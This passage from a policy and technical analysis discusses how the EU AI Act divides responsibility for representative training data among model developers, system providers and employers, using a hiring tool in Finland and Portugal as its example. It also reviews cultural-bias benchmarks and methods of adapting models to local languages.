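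Both studies tested models that are long out of date. Later work has moved towards asking people what they want from a model. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had representative samples of people in five countries choose between possible answers. People's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models. This is a problem for developers who hope to fix cultural bias by collecting preferences from more countries, because if every answer on offer expresses much the same values, people's choices reveal little about the values they would have preferred.

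### Whether surveys can measure a model's values

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell challenged the survey method, arguing that it depends on three assumptions. The first is that the results come from the model and not from the layout of the questions. The second is that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues predicts its agreement on others. The third is that instructions can reliably make a model answer as a member of that culture would. In their experiments, all three assumptions often failed, and small changes in method could change which culture a model seemed to resemble.

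The order of answer options can change which country a model appears to resemble. Suppose 45% of people in country A and 65% in country B agree with a statement. A model agrees 70% of the time when "agree" is the first option and 40% when it is the second. A researcher who lists "agree" first will conclude that the model resembles country B, and one who lists it second will conclude that it resembles country A. Both would have measured correctly but learned little about the model's values.

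Researchers can deal with the order of the options by varying the order and wording and averaging the results, as defenders of surveys may recommend. In the example, the average is 55%, exactly halfway between the two countries, which is less misleading than either of the other results. Averaging does not deal with the other two assumptions. A model might match Finnish opinion on taxation but differ from it on religion, and averaging would not justify calling its values Finnish.

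Another reply is that instability is itself informative. If a model's answer on whether a career break counts against an applicant changes with the order of the instructions, an employer needs to know that, whichever country's views the answer resembles. This seems right, but the test then measures whether the model gives the same answer to the same case, rather than whose values it represents. A system provider can check that consistency directly on its own task.

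For Article 10, checking how the tool ranks applications is more useful than comparing the model's answers with surveys. A model could give typically American answers about marriage and still rank Finnish nurses correctly, because the ranking doesn't depend on those opinions. It could also match Finnish survey answers closely but undervalue applicants who describe their achievements modestly. A cultural difference is relevant to the ranking tool if it changes the order of the applicants. Surveys can suggest which differences to look for, such as attitudes to age or to working mothers, but the provider needs applications to find out whether those differences affect the ranking.

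### From a benchmark gap to a failure in use

A model can have a high average score on a benchmark and still fail completely at the task that matters. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions in a Finnish test concerned professional qualifications, a model that got all 20 wrong could still score 98%. A large gap in scores between languages can also be harmless, if the model's errors are all on a subject the task doesn't involve, such as folk music.

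Whether an error does harm also depends on who competes with whom. If the ranking tool scores applicants out of 100, scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer interviews everyone above 70, about 16% of applicants get an interview. If the tool processes Swedish slightly less accurately and gives every Swedish CV five points too few, only about 7% of Swedish-speaking applicants get an interview, which is less than half as many as without the error.

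If an employer in Porto receives only Portuguese CVs and interviews the top ten, a five-point error on every CV doesn't change who is interviewed, because the ranking stays the same. A benchmark would record the same gap if the applicants wrote in several languages, but the error could then change the ranking. Article 10's link between data and setting matters because the mix of applicants determines whether a weakness in one language puts the people who use it at a disadvantage.

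Equal benchmark scores don't rule out unequal treatment. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what job the speaker was likely to have. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They drew an unjustified conclusion from how a person wrote, which is a different problem from lacking knowledge. The judgements were hypothetical and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the study identifies a kind of error to test for but doesn't show how often current hiring tools make it.

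### What the evidence covers in high-risk uses

Some of the most relevant benchmarks are in medicine. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) compiled medical questions from across Africa in *AfriMed-QA*. According to *KGARevion* (2024), a paper on a medical question-answering system, the dataset has 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries and 32 medical specialties. Models did worse on the dataset's multiple-choice questions than on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

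That result fits the view that models know American medicine best, but the models may also have been trained on some of the American exam questions, which have been online for years. According to *KGARevion*, the African questions came from health systems whose data are not online. The models may therefore have had an unfair advantage on the American exam as well as a real weakness in African medicine, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

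Developers' own reports on health give less detail about language and country. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts to grade a model's responses in 5,000 conversations with patients, and reported a score of 66.7%. The system card does not break this score down by language or country. A hospital in Porto could not tell from the card whether the model can identify which medicines are available in Portugal or correctly interpret how patients there describe their symptoms.

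Even a perfect breakdown of results would only measure how well a model answers questions, which is different from how well it does the work. Romanou and colleagues state that a high score on their benchmark does not show that a model is safe to deploy in the countries the benchmark covers, since a model that picks the right option in an exam may still give unsafe advice in conversation. The gap is wider for other high-risk uses. A model that passes a Finnish history exam may be unable to mark one fairly, and a model that can state the rules on consumer credit may be unable to judge who will repay a loan.

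None of the benchmarks above tests models on ranking job applicants, marking students' essays or scoring borrowers in different countries. A system provider can still use them to decide what to examine first in its own tests, for example applicants who write in a less common language, local qualifications, and any task for which it has chosen a small model.

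## How responsibility is divided between model developer, system provider and deployer

A benchmark can suggest where a ranking tool is likely to fail, but a company still has to run the tests and take responsibility for the results. The fifth premise of the impossibility argument is that the people who know the setting cannot see or change the model's training data. Testing this premise requires tracing what information passes from the developer that holds the data to the employer that knows the applicants.

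### What the model developer must disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to describe its training data in three documents, each for a different reader.

The developer gives its fullest account of the data to public authorities. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it records how many data points it used, their scope and main characteristics, how it obtained and selected them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and for bias. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk profile. The developer gives this file on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

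System providers get a shorter document. Most of the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII* are technical, such as file formats, the number of parameters and the licence. The developer must also state the type and origin of the data and how it curated them, for example by cleaning and filtering. The software company in the recruitment example might learn that the developer used filtered web pages, licensed books and computer code, but not necessarily how much of the text was in Finnish or whether any of it concerned hiring.

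The third document is a public summary of the training content. Providers fill in a European Commission template with the amount of text, video and other content in broad ranges, the data's general characteristics and a list of sources, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* calls the result "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". A summary might show that the data include Finnish, but not whether they include enough about Finnish working life.

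The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, adds a Model Documentation Form. Developers that sign the code use the form to record details such as the model's intended purpose and known limitations. Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely keeps the division between the two annexes, so authorities still learn much more than customers do. They conclude that the code leaves the main information gaps open.

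That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because Annex XII lists what customers must receive "at least". Article 53 also requires documentation that enables system providers to understand the model's capabilities and limits and comply with their own duties. The European Commission's *Recital 101* gives the same reason for the disclosure rules, although it asks only for "proportionate" measures. Developers that sign the code also promise to answer a system provider's further questions, normally within 14 days, when the provider needs the answers to comply. The software company can therefore ask for more than the list contains, but the developer can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

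### What a written agreement can add

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully (European Commission, *Article 25*). The Digital Omnibus amended this requirement, Article 25(4), which now expressly lists AI models among the things supplied. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. A developer that lets anyone download its model may therefore have to make written agreements with companies it doesn't know about.

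*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what such an agreement should cover for Article 10. The supplier would describe the type and general content of its data, its quality checks and its methods of correcting bias. Where available, it would add quality metrics, records of what the data sets contain, known gaps and the results of bias assessments. It would provide all this information separately for training, validation and test data.

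Schnurr also proposes that a supplier could decline a request that is not necessary for a specific legal duty, and that the strength of a request would depend on how much the supplied part affects the system's risks. By that measure, the software company has a strong claim to information, because the model reads and scores every CV. The limits would also help keep the developer's workload manageable. If 5,000 system providers each sent a developer 20 questions, the developer would have to write 100,000 answers, many of them identical. Schnurr recommends that suppliers publish whatever is neither sensitive nor specific to one customer.

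Responsibility is less clear when the software company has no contract with the developer. Many companies rent models through a cloud service that hosts several developers' models. Schnurr suggests that information should pass along the existing chain of contracts, so that the cloud service asks the developer and passes on the answer. But Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, and largely does not address contracts further up the chain. If the cloud service never secured a right to ask about training data, its contract does not oblige the developer to answer the software company's question.

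Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, unless they knew of and accepted such a use. Article 25(4) contains no such exception. This exception would protect a supplier whose product ends up in a hiring tool without its knowledge, but it would also give large developers more bargaining power, since they could threaten to exclude recruitment whenever customers asked too many questions. Microsoft, which sells access to other firms' models, was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that published the paper.

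Trade secrets are the other obstacle. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. Developers can still rely on Recital 88, which Schnurr reads as protecting suppliers' trade secrets when they share information. He discusses one solution in which a trusted third party checks the confidential material. For instance, an auditor could count the Finnish and Swedish documents in the training data and tell the software company only whether the numbers exceed an agreed minimum. The companies could write this into their contract. Sending the information to an authority instead would need further guidance, because the duty in Article 25(4) is owed to the system provider.

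Small companies would benefit most from standard contract terms. Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office may recommend voluntary terms but has not yet published any. They point to clauses that a group of public buyers drafted with the Commission's support, and to samples from the Society for Computers and Law. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing its separate guidelines on Article 25, and in June Schnurr treated the main questions about the scope of Article 25(4) as open.

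### What the software company can and cannot obtain

The table lists what the software company might want in order to show that its data suit Finnish hiring. It applies the gap analysis of Punzi and colleagues and the wider wording of Article 53 to the ranking tool.

| What the company wants | Who is entitled to it under the Act | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Types and sources of training data | The company, in general terms | The public summary |
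| Methods of cleaning and filtering | The company, in general terms | A written agreement |
| Amount of text in Finnish and Swedish, or about hiring | Authorities | A written agreement or an auditor |
| How the developer chose its sources and rejected unsuitable ones | Authorities | A written agreement |
| Checks for bias in the training data | Authorities | A written agreement |
| Known weaknesses of the model | The company, as far as it needs them to understand the model | The company's own tests and published benchmarks |
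| Notice that the model has changed | The company, through updated documentation | An agreement on advance notice |
| The training data themselves | No one automatically | A developer that publishes its data |
| Results on Finnish job applications | The company must produce them | Employers can supply applications |

The company can find out whether the tool fails by testing it. The information it is least likely to obtain is information that would help it explain a failure. Schnurr similarly writes about accuracy that a provider can in principle test the finished system independently, although information from suppliers makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

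If the tool ranked Swedish-speaking nurses too low, tests would reveal the problem but not its cause, which could be too little Swedish text, too few Swedish diploma titles or biased opinions in the training text. Without the developer's help, the company would have to try remedies until one worked.

Choosing an open model helps with some of this. Punzi and colleagues' examples of evidence include methods that are available only for open models, such as using the model's internal workings to calculate which parts of a CV influenced the score. A company that runs its own copy can also decide when to change versions. With a rented model, the developer may replace the version that passed the tests, and the company would have to test the new one. But a model's parameters do not reveal its training data, and many developers of open models publish only the parameters.

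Public authorities are better placed than the company to obtain information about the model, because a national authority investigating the ranking tool can seek the AI Office's help. The authority might then discover a gap in the training data that the company could not have found, and hold it against the company's product. A company that had asked the developer about the data in writing and tested its tool thoroughly would at least have evidence that it had done what it could.

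### What the employer knows and owes

The employer in Tampere knows things neither company does, such as which diplomas its best nurses hold and how local applicants describe night work. As the deployer, it has lighter duties than the software company. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the tool performs. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the employer must also keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months and stop using the tool if it poses a risk.

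Article 26(4) requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Input data are what the system receives in use, such as a CV and a job description. Representativeness is a strange standard for a single CV, which describes only one person, but it makes more sense for inputs that affect many applicants. For example, the tool might let the employer upload ten CVs of successful employees as examples of a good match. If all ten people studied in Finnish, the examples could lower the ranking of everyone who studied in Swedish. The employer is responsible for these examples because it chose them.

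The employer controls what happens to applications before the tool processes them, though not what applicants write. If it scans only the first page of each CV, the scans may leave out half the work experience of people with long careers. Article 26(4) therefore covers mistakes that would occur even if the model's training data were ideal.

Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that recruits nurses with the tool, unlike a private factory, would have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. The hospital's assessment might be the first document to mention Swedish-speaking applicants, but the Act does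 not require the hospital to send it to the software company or the developer.

The software company may have as much trouble getting information from its customers as from its supplier. It must monitor the tool after sale and may use data from deployers, but an employer can be reluctant to share job applications that contain personal data. A contract could require the employer to report how often recruiters overrule the tool and for which languages, without handing over any CVs.

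The employer also needs enough information about the tool to meet its duties to applicants. A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Punzi and colleagues point out that when the system provider lacks information about the model, so does the deployer and, in turn, the rejected applicant.

An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes a provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's original provider must give the employer documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* says it is hard to imagine how such an employer could meet the duties on training data, even with the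 original provider's full cooperation.

### How far the fifth premise holds

The fifth premise is largely correct for most rented models. The software company cannot inspect the pre-training data, and the employer is unlikely even to see the Annex XII document. But a developer that sells its own hiring tool can examine its data, and some developers publish theirs. A customer with enough bargaining power may also obtain detailed answers by contract.

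The second half of the premise, that these people cannot change the data, supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Even a developer with complete control of the pre-training data can't improve a finished model merely by correcting the data, because the corrections have no effect until someone trains the model again.

The premise is also hard to reconcile with the third premise, that Article 10 covers pre-training data. Under Article 53 and Article 25(4), the information the company may request depends on what it needs in order to comply. If Article 10 covers pre-training data, the company needs to know a good deal about them, so it has a broader right to information. If Article 10 covers only test data, the company has little right to information about pre-training data, but also little legal need for it. The impossibility argument succeeds only if the duty is broad while trade secrets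 keep the right narrow. That is possible, but a court that wanted the Act to work would have reason to avoid reading it that way.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a model developer

The software company can change the rented model's parameters by training it further. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this makes the company a model developer only in exceptional cases. In those cases, it owes the Article 53 documents in addition to its duties for the tool.

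Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Full fine-tuning takes roughly the same computation per token (a word or word fragment that the model processes) as the original training. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would therefore reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. Fine-tuning the model three times over on 4,000 job applications of 2,000 tokens each would process 24 million tokens, about 1/200,000 of the threshold.

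A company that can't find out or estimate the original computation uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for most models, and a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. If the model in the example had 100 billion parameters, the fine-tuning would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, still less than 1/2,000 of the lower figure.

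Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning a model on four thousand past decisions by prejudiced recruiters could alter who gets an interview, yet require almost no computation. Teichmann suggests asking instead whether the company significantly altered the model's behaviour or adapted it for a high-risk use. That test would cover the prejudiced fine-tuning, but it would also make nearly every company that adapts a model for recruitment a model developer. The computation threshold leaves no gap in the rules on high-risk systems, because the company is already the provider of the tool and its fine-tuning data fall under Article 10.

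### The case for a data duty on developers

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act that would have given developers of foundation models a duty to ensure the quality of their data. Its new Article 28b would have allowed them to use only data sets subject to appropriate data governance, including measures to examine the sources for suitability and bias. The duty would have applied even to models offered through an online service or under an open licence.

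The main argument for this approach is that a developer can correct a fault once for everyone. If a model undervalues Swedish nursing diplomas and 200 companies build hiring tools on it, each company must find the fault and work around it. Under the enacted rules, the developer can leave the fault in place as long as its documentation meets the requirements.

The main objection is that a developer cannot check its data against uses that nobody has planned yet. The Parliament's text avoided this problem by requiring suitable sources and checks for bias, but not data that represented any particular setting. This limited what the duty could achieve, because a developer could have examined its sources carefully, found no serious bias and still had too little Swedish in its data for the model to rank nurses well.

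The provision was dropped in negotiations with the member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, with developers following codes of conduct, and feared that stricter rules would hold back European developers. The compromise of December 2023 required documentation from all developers of general-purpose models, but required only developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. Annex XI keeps part of the Parliament's idea, since developers must describe how they detect unsuitable sources and biases, but they do not have to meet a standard for either.

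The Parliament had also proposed that small firms should not be bound by unfair contract terms that suppliers of AI components impose on them. The final Act drops this rule and relies on voluntary model contract terms. The software company therefore keeps the data duty but loses a proposed protection when it negotiates for information.

### The case for a duty on the system provider

The enacted rule follows the usual approach of product law, in which a manufacturer is responsible for the parts it buys. A carmaker, for example, is responsible for faulty brakes even if another firm made them. The software company chose the model, decided to sell the tool in Finland and can withdraw the tool if it does not work. Applicants and authorities also have one company to hold responsible, rather than several that blame one another.

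But a carmaker can take a brake apart and usually find another supplier. The software company may have only a few good enough models to choose from, all from developers far larger than itself. If it asks how much Finnish text the training data contains and the developer refuses to say, it can accept the refusal or use a weaker model. The rule may therefore favour developers that sell their own hiring tools. These developers must meet both sets of duties, as Punzi and colleagues note, but they do not have to negotiate for access to the data.

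Testing also takes up a larger share of a small company's working time, because the number of applications needed to detect a given difference in error rates doesn't depend on company size. Testing two groups in five countries took about 1,100 hours in the earlier example. If employees work 1,600 hours a year, that is 7% of the annual working time of a company with ten people and 0.07% for one with a thousand. The amending law simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, but it left the representativeness requirement unchanged. Small companies could reduce the work by sharing a set of judged applications, as long as nobody trained a model on it.

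Some critics think the high-risk duties demand too much of everyone. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to "overregulation and excessive demand" and argues that the postponement left the Act's faults in place. The article's examples are unfinished standards, overlapping conformity assessments, the computing threshold for the most powerful models and weak incentives to join supervised test schemes. None of these concerns the data rule, but two of Raposo's arguments also apply to it. Raposo doubts that one standard can suit fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and "sufficiently representative" will mean different things in each. Raposo also argues that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time.

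Both arguments support making Article 10 clearer, for example by publishing acceptable sample sizes for common uses, but they do not show that a company should be free to sell a hiring tool in Finland without testing it on Finnish applications. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* takes a middle position, arguing that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, but that its own provisions can be used to correct this.

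### Dividing the duty by four principles

Teichmann proposes dividing responsibility by four principles, which he finds reflected in the Act and in writing on risk regulation. The control principle makes those who decide how a system is designed or used responsible for those decisions. The foreseeability principle places responsibility on whoever could reasonably have anticipated the harm. The benefit principle, which resembles the polluter-pays rule, assigns costs to those who profit. Under the capability principle, responsibility depends on who has the skill, resources and access to prevent the problem.

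These principles explain much of the Act. For example, only the developer can search the training data for private information, and only the hospital can make sure that its doctors do not rely too heavily on a diagnosis. The principles are less decisive when several parties contribute to the same failure. Suppose again that the ranking tool undervalues Swedish diplomas because the model has seen few of them. Control and capability point to the developer, which could have included more of them in the training data. Foreseeability points to the software company, which knew it was selling in a country with two official languages. All three parties benefit from the tool, so benefit alone does not determine which of them is responsible.

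For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can correct it. Here that is the developer, but the enacted law makes the software company responsible. Article 53 requires developers to document their data and curation methods, a duty they could meet by accurately describing poor data. Teichmann describes the article as requiring them to apply appropriate data governance, which is a stronger duty and makes the gap between the suggested test and the law look smaller.

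The principles are more useful if they divide the work into tasks. The developer would report what its data contain and where they are sparse. The software company would test the tool on Finnish applications, and the employer would report rankings that its recruiters found strange. This division is close to the enacted system, but with better information, and Teichmann's proposals support it. They include a standard form for describing models, contract clauses recommended by the AI Office, a duty to notify customers of newly discovered risks and an online portal where developers would publish their documents. However, nobody has to add the missing Swedish text under this division. If the developer sees no commercial reason to add it, the software company must correct the fault in some other way or stop selling the tool in Finland.

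### How the United States and China assign responsibility

According to Teichmann, US law places the main legal responsibility on the organisations that use AI. Employers are liable for discriminatory hiring under civil rights law and then press their suppliers for bias audits, documentation and compensation clauses. Large employers can do this effectively, but a clinic with twelve employees has little leverage over a software company, much as the software company has little leverage over the model developer.

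China regulates the data more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public, including through a programming interface. Article 7 requires these companies to use data and underlying models from lawful sources in training, and to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data and make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The duty covers both pre-training and later training and does not depend on a particular use, so a company can't avoid it by claiming that its model has no specific setting. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which could leave out a hiring tool that an employer builds for itself.

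In a 2024 technical document, for example, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned such a duty into numerical thresholds. Companies must reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. The document also calls for several sources for each language and type of data.

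These checks are much easier than testing whether data represent a setting, and the company that holds the data performs them. But the sampling test detects content that should not be there, much of it political, and can't detect what is missing. A data set with no Tibetan text could pass it. A European rule of the same kind could require a developer to remove unlawful material from its Finnish data without requiring it to have any Finnish job applications.

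## Adapting the model: further training on local data

A software company that can't add Swedish text to a model's pre-training data can still train the finished model further. It can continue pre-training on local text, fine-tune the model on worked examples, or train it on local people's preferences. Each method changes the model's parameters but not the original pre-training data. The company needs either its own copy of the model or a developer that offers further training as a service.

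### Continued pre-training on local text

In pre-training, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Continued pre-training extends this training to text from the setting, such as Finnish newspapers and job advertisements. The text needs no labels, but the method usually takes tens of millions of tokens or more. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) describes the aim as teaching the model a language's vocabulary, grammar and style before teaching it any task. The method can improve a model's Finnish, but it does not teach the model how a Finnish hospital compares nurses.

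Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, adapted nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to Québec French by training each on 30 million tokens. Before and after this training, they tested whether each model could pick the meaning of a Québec expression from ten options. The score of CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, rose from 27.5 to 35.7 out of 100 when it was trained only on formal text. The scores of the two models that started highest fell by 1.4 and 2.2 points.

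The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Training only on informal text, such as forums and social media, lowered the score of eight of the nine models. CroissantLLM's gain came mainly from older Québec literature. It scored 33.7 after training on a mixture of all sources, but only 28.3 when the literature was left out. Doubling an evenly mixed set to 60 million tokens left the score almost unchanged, at 33.8. The version trained without literature was the best at predicting unseen Québec text, so a company choosing a mixture by this common measure would have picked one of the worst. Khan and colleagues used a training method that makes fairly small changes to a model, and they caution that other methods might do more for strong models.

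*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain for Japanese. It tested models on 150 questions about Japanese culture, with answers scored from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.63, while Swallow, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text and instructions, averaged 5.69.

### Fine-tuning on local examples

Fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and correct answers. The software company might use 4,000 past applications, each with recruiters' verdicts, and adjust the model until it tends to give the same verdicts. Fine-tuning takes far less data than continued pre-training, but people have to produce or check the answers. It mainly changes how the model performs a task, and a few thousand examples can add only limited knowledge of a language.

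Adjusting every parameter of a large model is often too expensive, according to *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses

W + B × A,

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The company can keep one adapter for Finland and another for Portugal, or remove both and have the original model back. LoRA also works for continued pre-training, and Khan and colleagues used it for all nine models.

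Fine-tuning can help even when a model has little ability in the language. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for Wolof, a major language of Senegal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score for understanding Wolof rose from 0.12 to 0.26 and its score for writing it rose from 0.06 to 0.26, though both scores were still low.

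Early attempts to fine-tune models for a culture relied on opinion surveys. CultureLLM (2024) used answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and CulturePark (2024) used text about beliefs, norms and customs. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, re-tested the survey method. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures and had the models judge whether texts from each culture were offensive. After survey training, the average score of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell slightly, from 30.0 to 28.0. The base version, which had no instruction training, improved from 23.8 to 27.2, at least partly because it gave fewer unusable answers.

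The adapters also failed to specialise. If survey training had taught each model its own culture, the Korean adapter should have done best on Korean texts and the Greek one on Greek texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results. The average would be 1.0 if every adapter did best on its own culture. It was 0.76 with survey data alone and 0.89 when the training data also described everyday situations and the norms that apply to them. This favours training the ranking tool on examples of recruiters' decisions over general statements about what Finns value.

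### Training on local people's preferences

For preference training, people compare or rate several answers to the same question, and the model learns to favour those they preferred. This suits tasks in which people recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reduces the loss

−log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)]).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 when training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The only facts about the culture in the formula are those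 in the answers that people rated.

Guo and colleagues collected about 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Nine models wrote nearly all of the answers, and native speakers rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated answer to each question for training. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, improved from 6.49 to 6.90 on Chinese questions, from 5.33 to 5.85 on Arab ones and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese ones. Larger sets of general preference data, which concerned honesty and helpfulness, helped the model less on all three cultures.

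Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. In Chinese, Mistral 7B, the weakest model they trained, improved only from 3.53 to 3.61. But Llama 3.1 8B started almost as low, at 3.78, and gained 1.1 points, so a low starting score does not rule out a large gain. In Japanese, preference training raised the original Llama model from 2.63 to 3.11 and Swallow, the version with continued pre-training, from 5.69 to 6.01. These gains were much smaller than the gain from continued pre-training. With both kinds of training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (5.82), but well below GPT-4o (8.27). GPT-4o also graded the answers and may have favoured its own.

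Another limitation is that only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers gave the main ratings. Others who repeated part of the work largely agreed with them, but a group this small cannot show how opinion varies within a country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the answers raters are given to judge also limit what a model can learn from their ratings.

### Models built for a region or for many languages

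Several governments have paid for their own models. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes BgGPT, a Bulgarian model. In late 2024, BgGPT beat some versions of ChatGPT and Llama on Bulgarian school exams, especially models of its own size. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so newer comparisons are more useful.

In *SEA-LION-v4.8*, AI Singapore (2026) adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models to Southeast Asia. It continued pre-training the smaller model (30 billion parameters) on 150 billion tokens and the larger one (120 billion parameters) on 33.5 billion. Much of the data consisted of questions and answers, reasoning, code and translations. AI Singapore then trained the models on instructions and on feedback from a stronger model. On AI Singapore's own regional test, the larger model's average score over seven languages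 rose from 49.3 to 63.4, with Tamil scores rising from 21.8 to 56.4 and Burmese scores from 5.0 to 31.4. The smaller model's average rose from 46.9 to 51.6. These gains reflect the whole process, so they do not show how much continued pre-training contributed.

AI Singapore compared its models only with Nemotron models, so it remains unknown how SEA-LION performs against the leading commercial models. GPT-4o averaged 68.9 over five languages on an earlier version of the test, described in *SEA-HELM* (2025). That score can't be compared with the new ones because AI Singapore has since added languages and tasks.

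The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed the model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained its first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued its pre-training on text, images and audio. The new 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.8% on questions about Switzerland, compared with 77.8% for Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model less than half its size. Gemma 4 31B trailed the leading commercial models on facts from local sources in the 91-language exam benchmark described earlier, so Apertus is probably even further behind them.

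Results for translation vary more. The scores below, which range from 0 to 100, measure how closely the characters of a translation match those of a reference translation.

| Translation | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Portuguese | 64.0 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| English to Finnish | 61.8 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| English to Swedish | 61.3 | 61.4 | 63.9 |
| English to Swahili (Kenya) | 50.7 | 44.2 | 62.0 |
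| English to Serbian (Cyrillic) | 54.9 | 8.2 | 59.3 |
| German to Romansh (standard form) | 56.0 | 65.7 | 49.3 |

Apertus 1.5 does much better than the larger general-purpose model in Romansh, a Swiss language with few speakers. It also leads in the five regional varieties that Xu and colleagues tested. The larger model is better in Finnish and Portuguese. A regional model is therefore most promising for a language that matters locally but that developers of general-purpose models have largely neglected. A strong general-purpose model is probably the better starting point for the employers in Porto and Tampere.

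### Lost skills

The table also shows that further training can harm a model. Apertus 1.5 got worse at Swahili and appears to have almost lost the ability to write Serbian, although it may have answered in the Latin alphabet, which would lower this score sharply. The Wolof fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's scores from 0.80 to 0.30 on a coding test, from 0.54 to 0.25 on following instructions, and from 0.62 to 0.12 on calling software functions. A ranking tool does not need to write code, but it must follow the company's instructions on how to rank.

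Averages can hide such losses. CroissantLLM learned Québec expressions from formal text, but its score on a test of reading comprehension in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7. The test had only 178 questions, but the drop is too large to be due to chance alone. Khan and colleagues then tried replay, in which developers mix some general text into the local text. When half of the training text was in standard French, the model scored 50.1 in reading, compared with 40.8 for the same Québec mixture without replay. It also kept its gain on expressions. Its average over four standard French tests hardly changed, because its score for judging film reviews fell.

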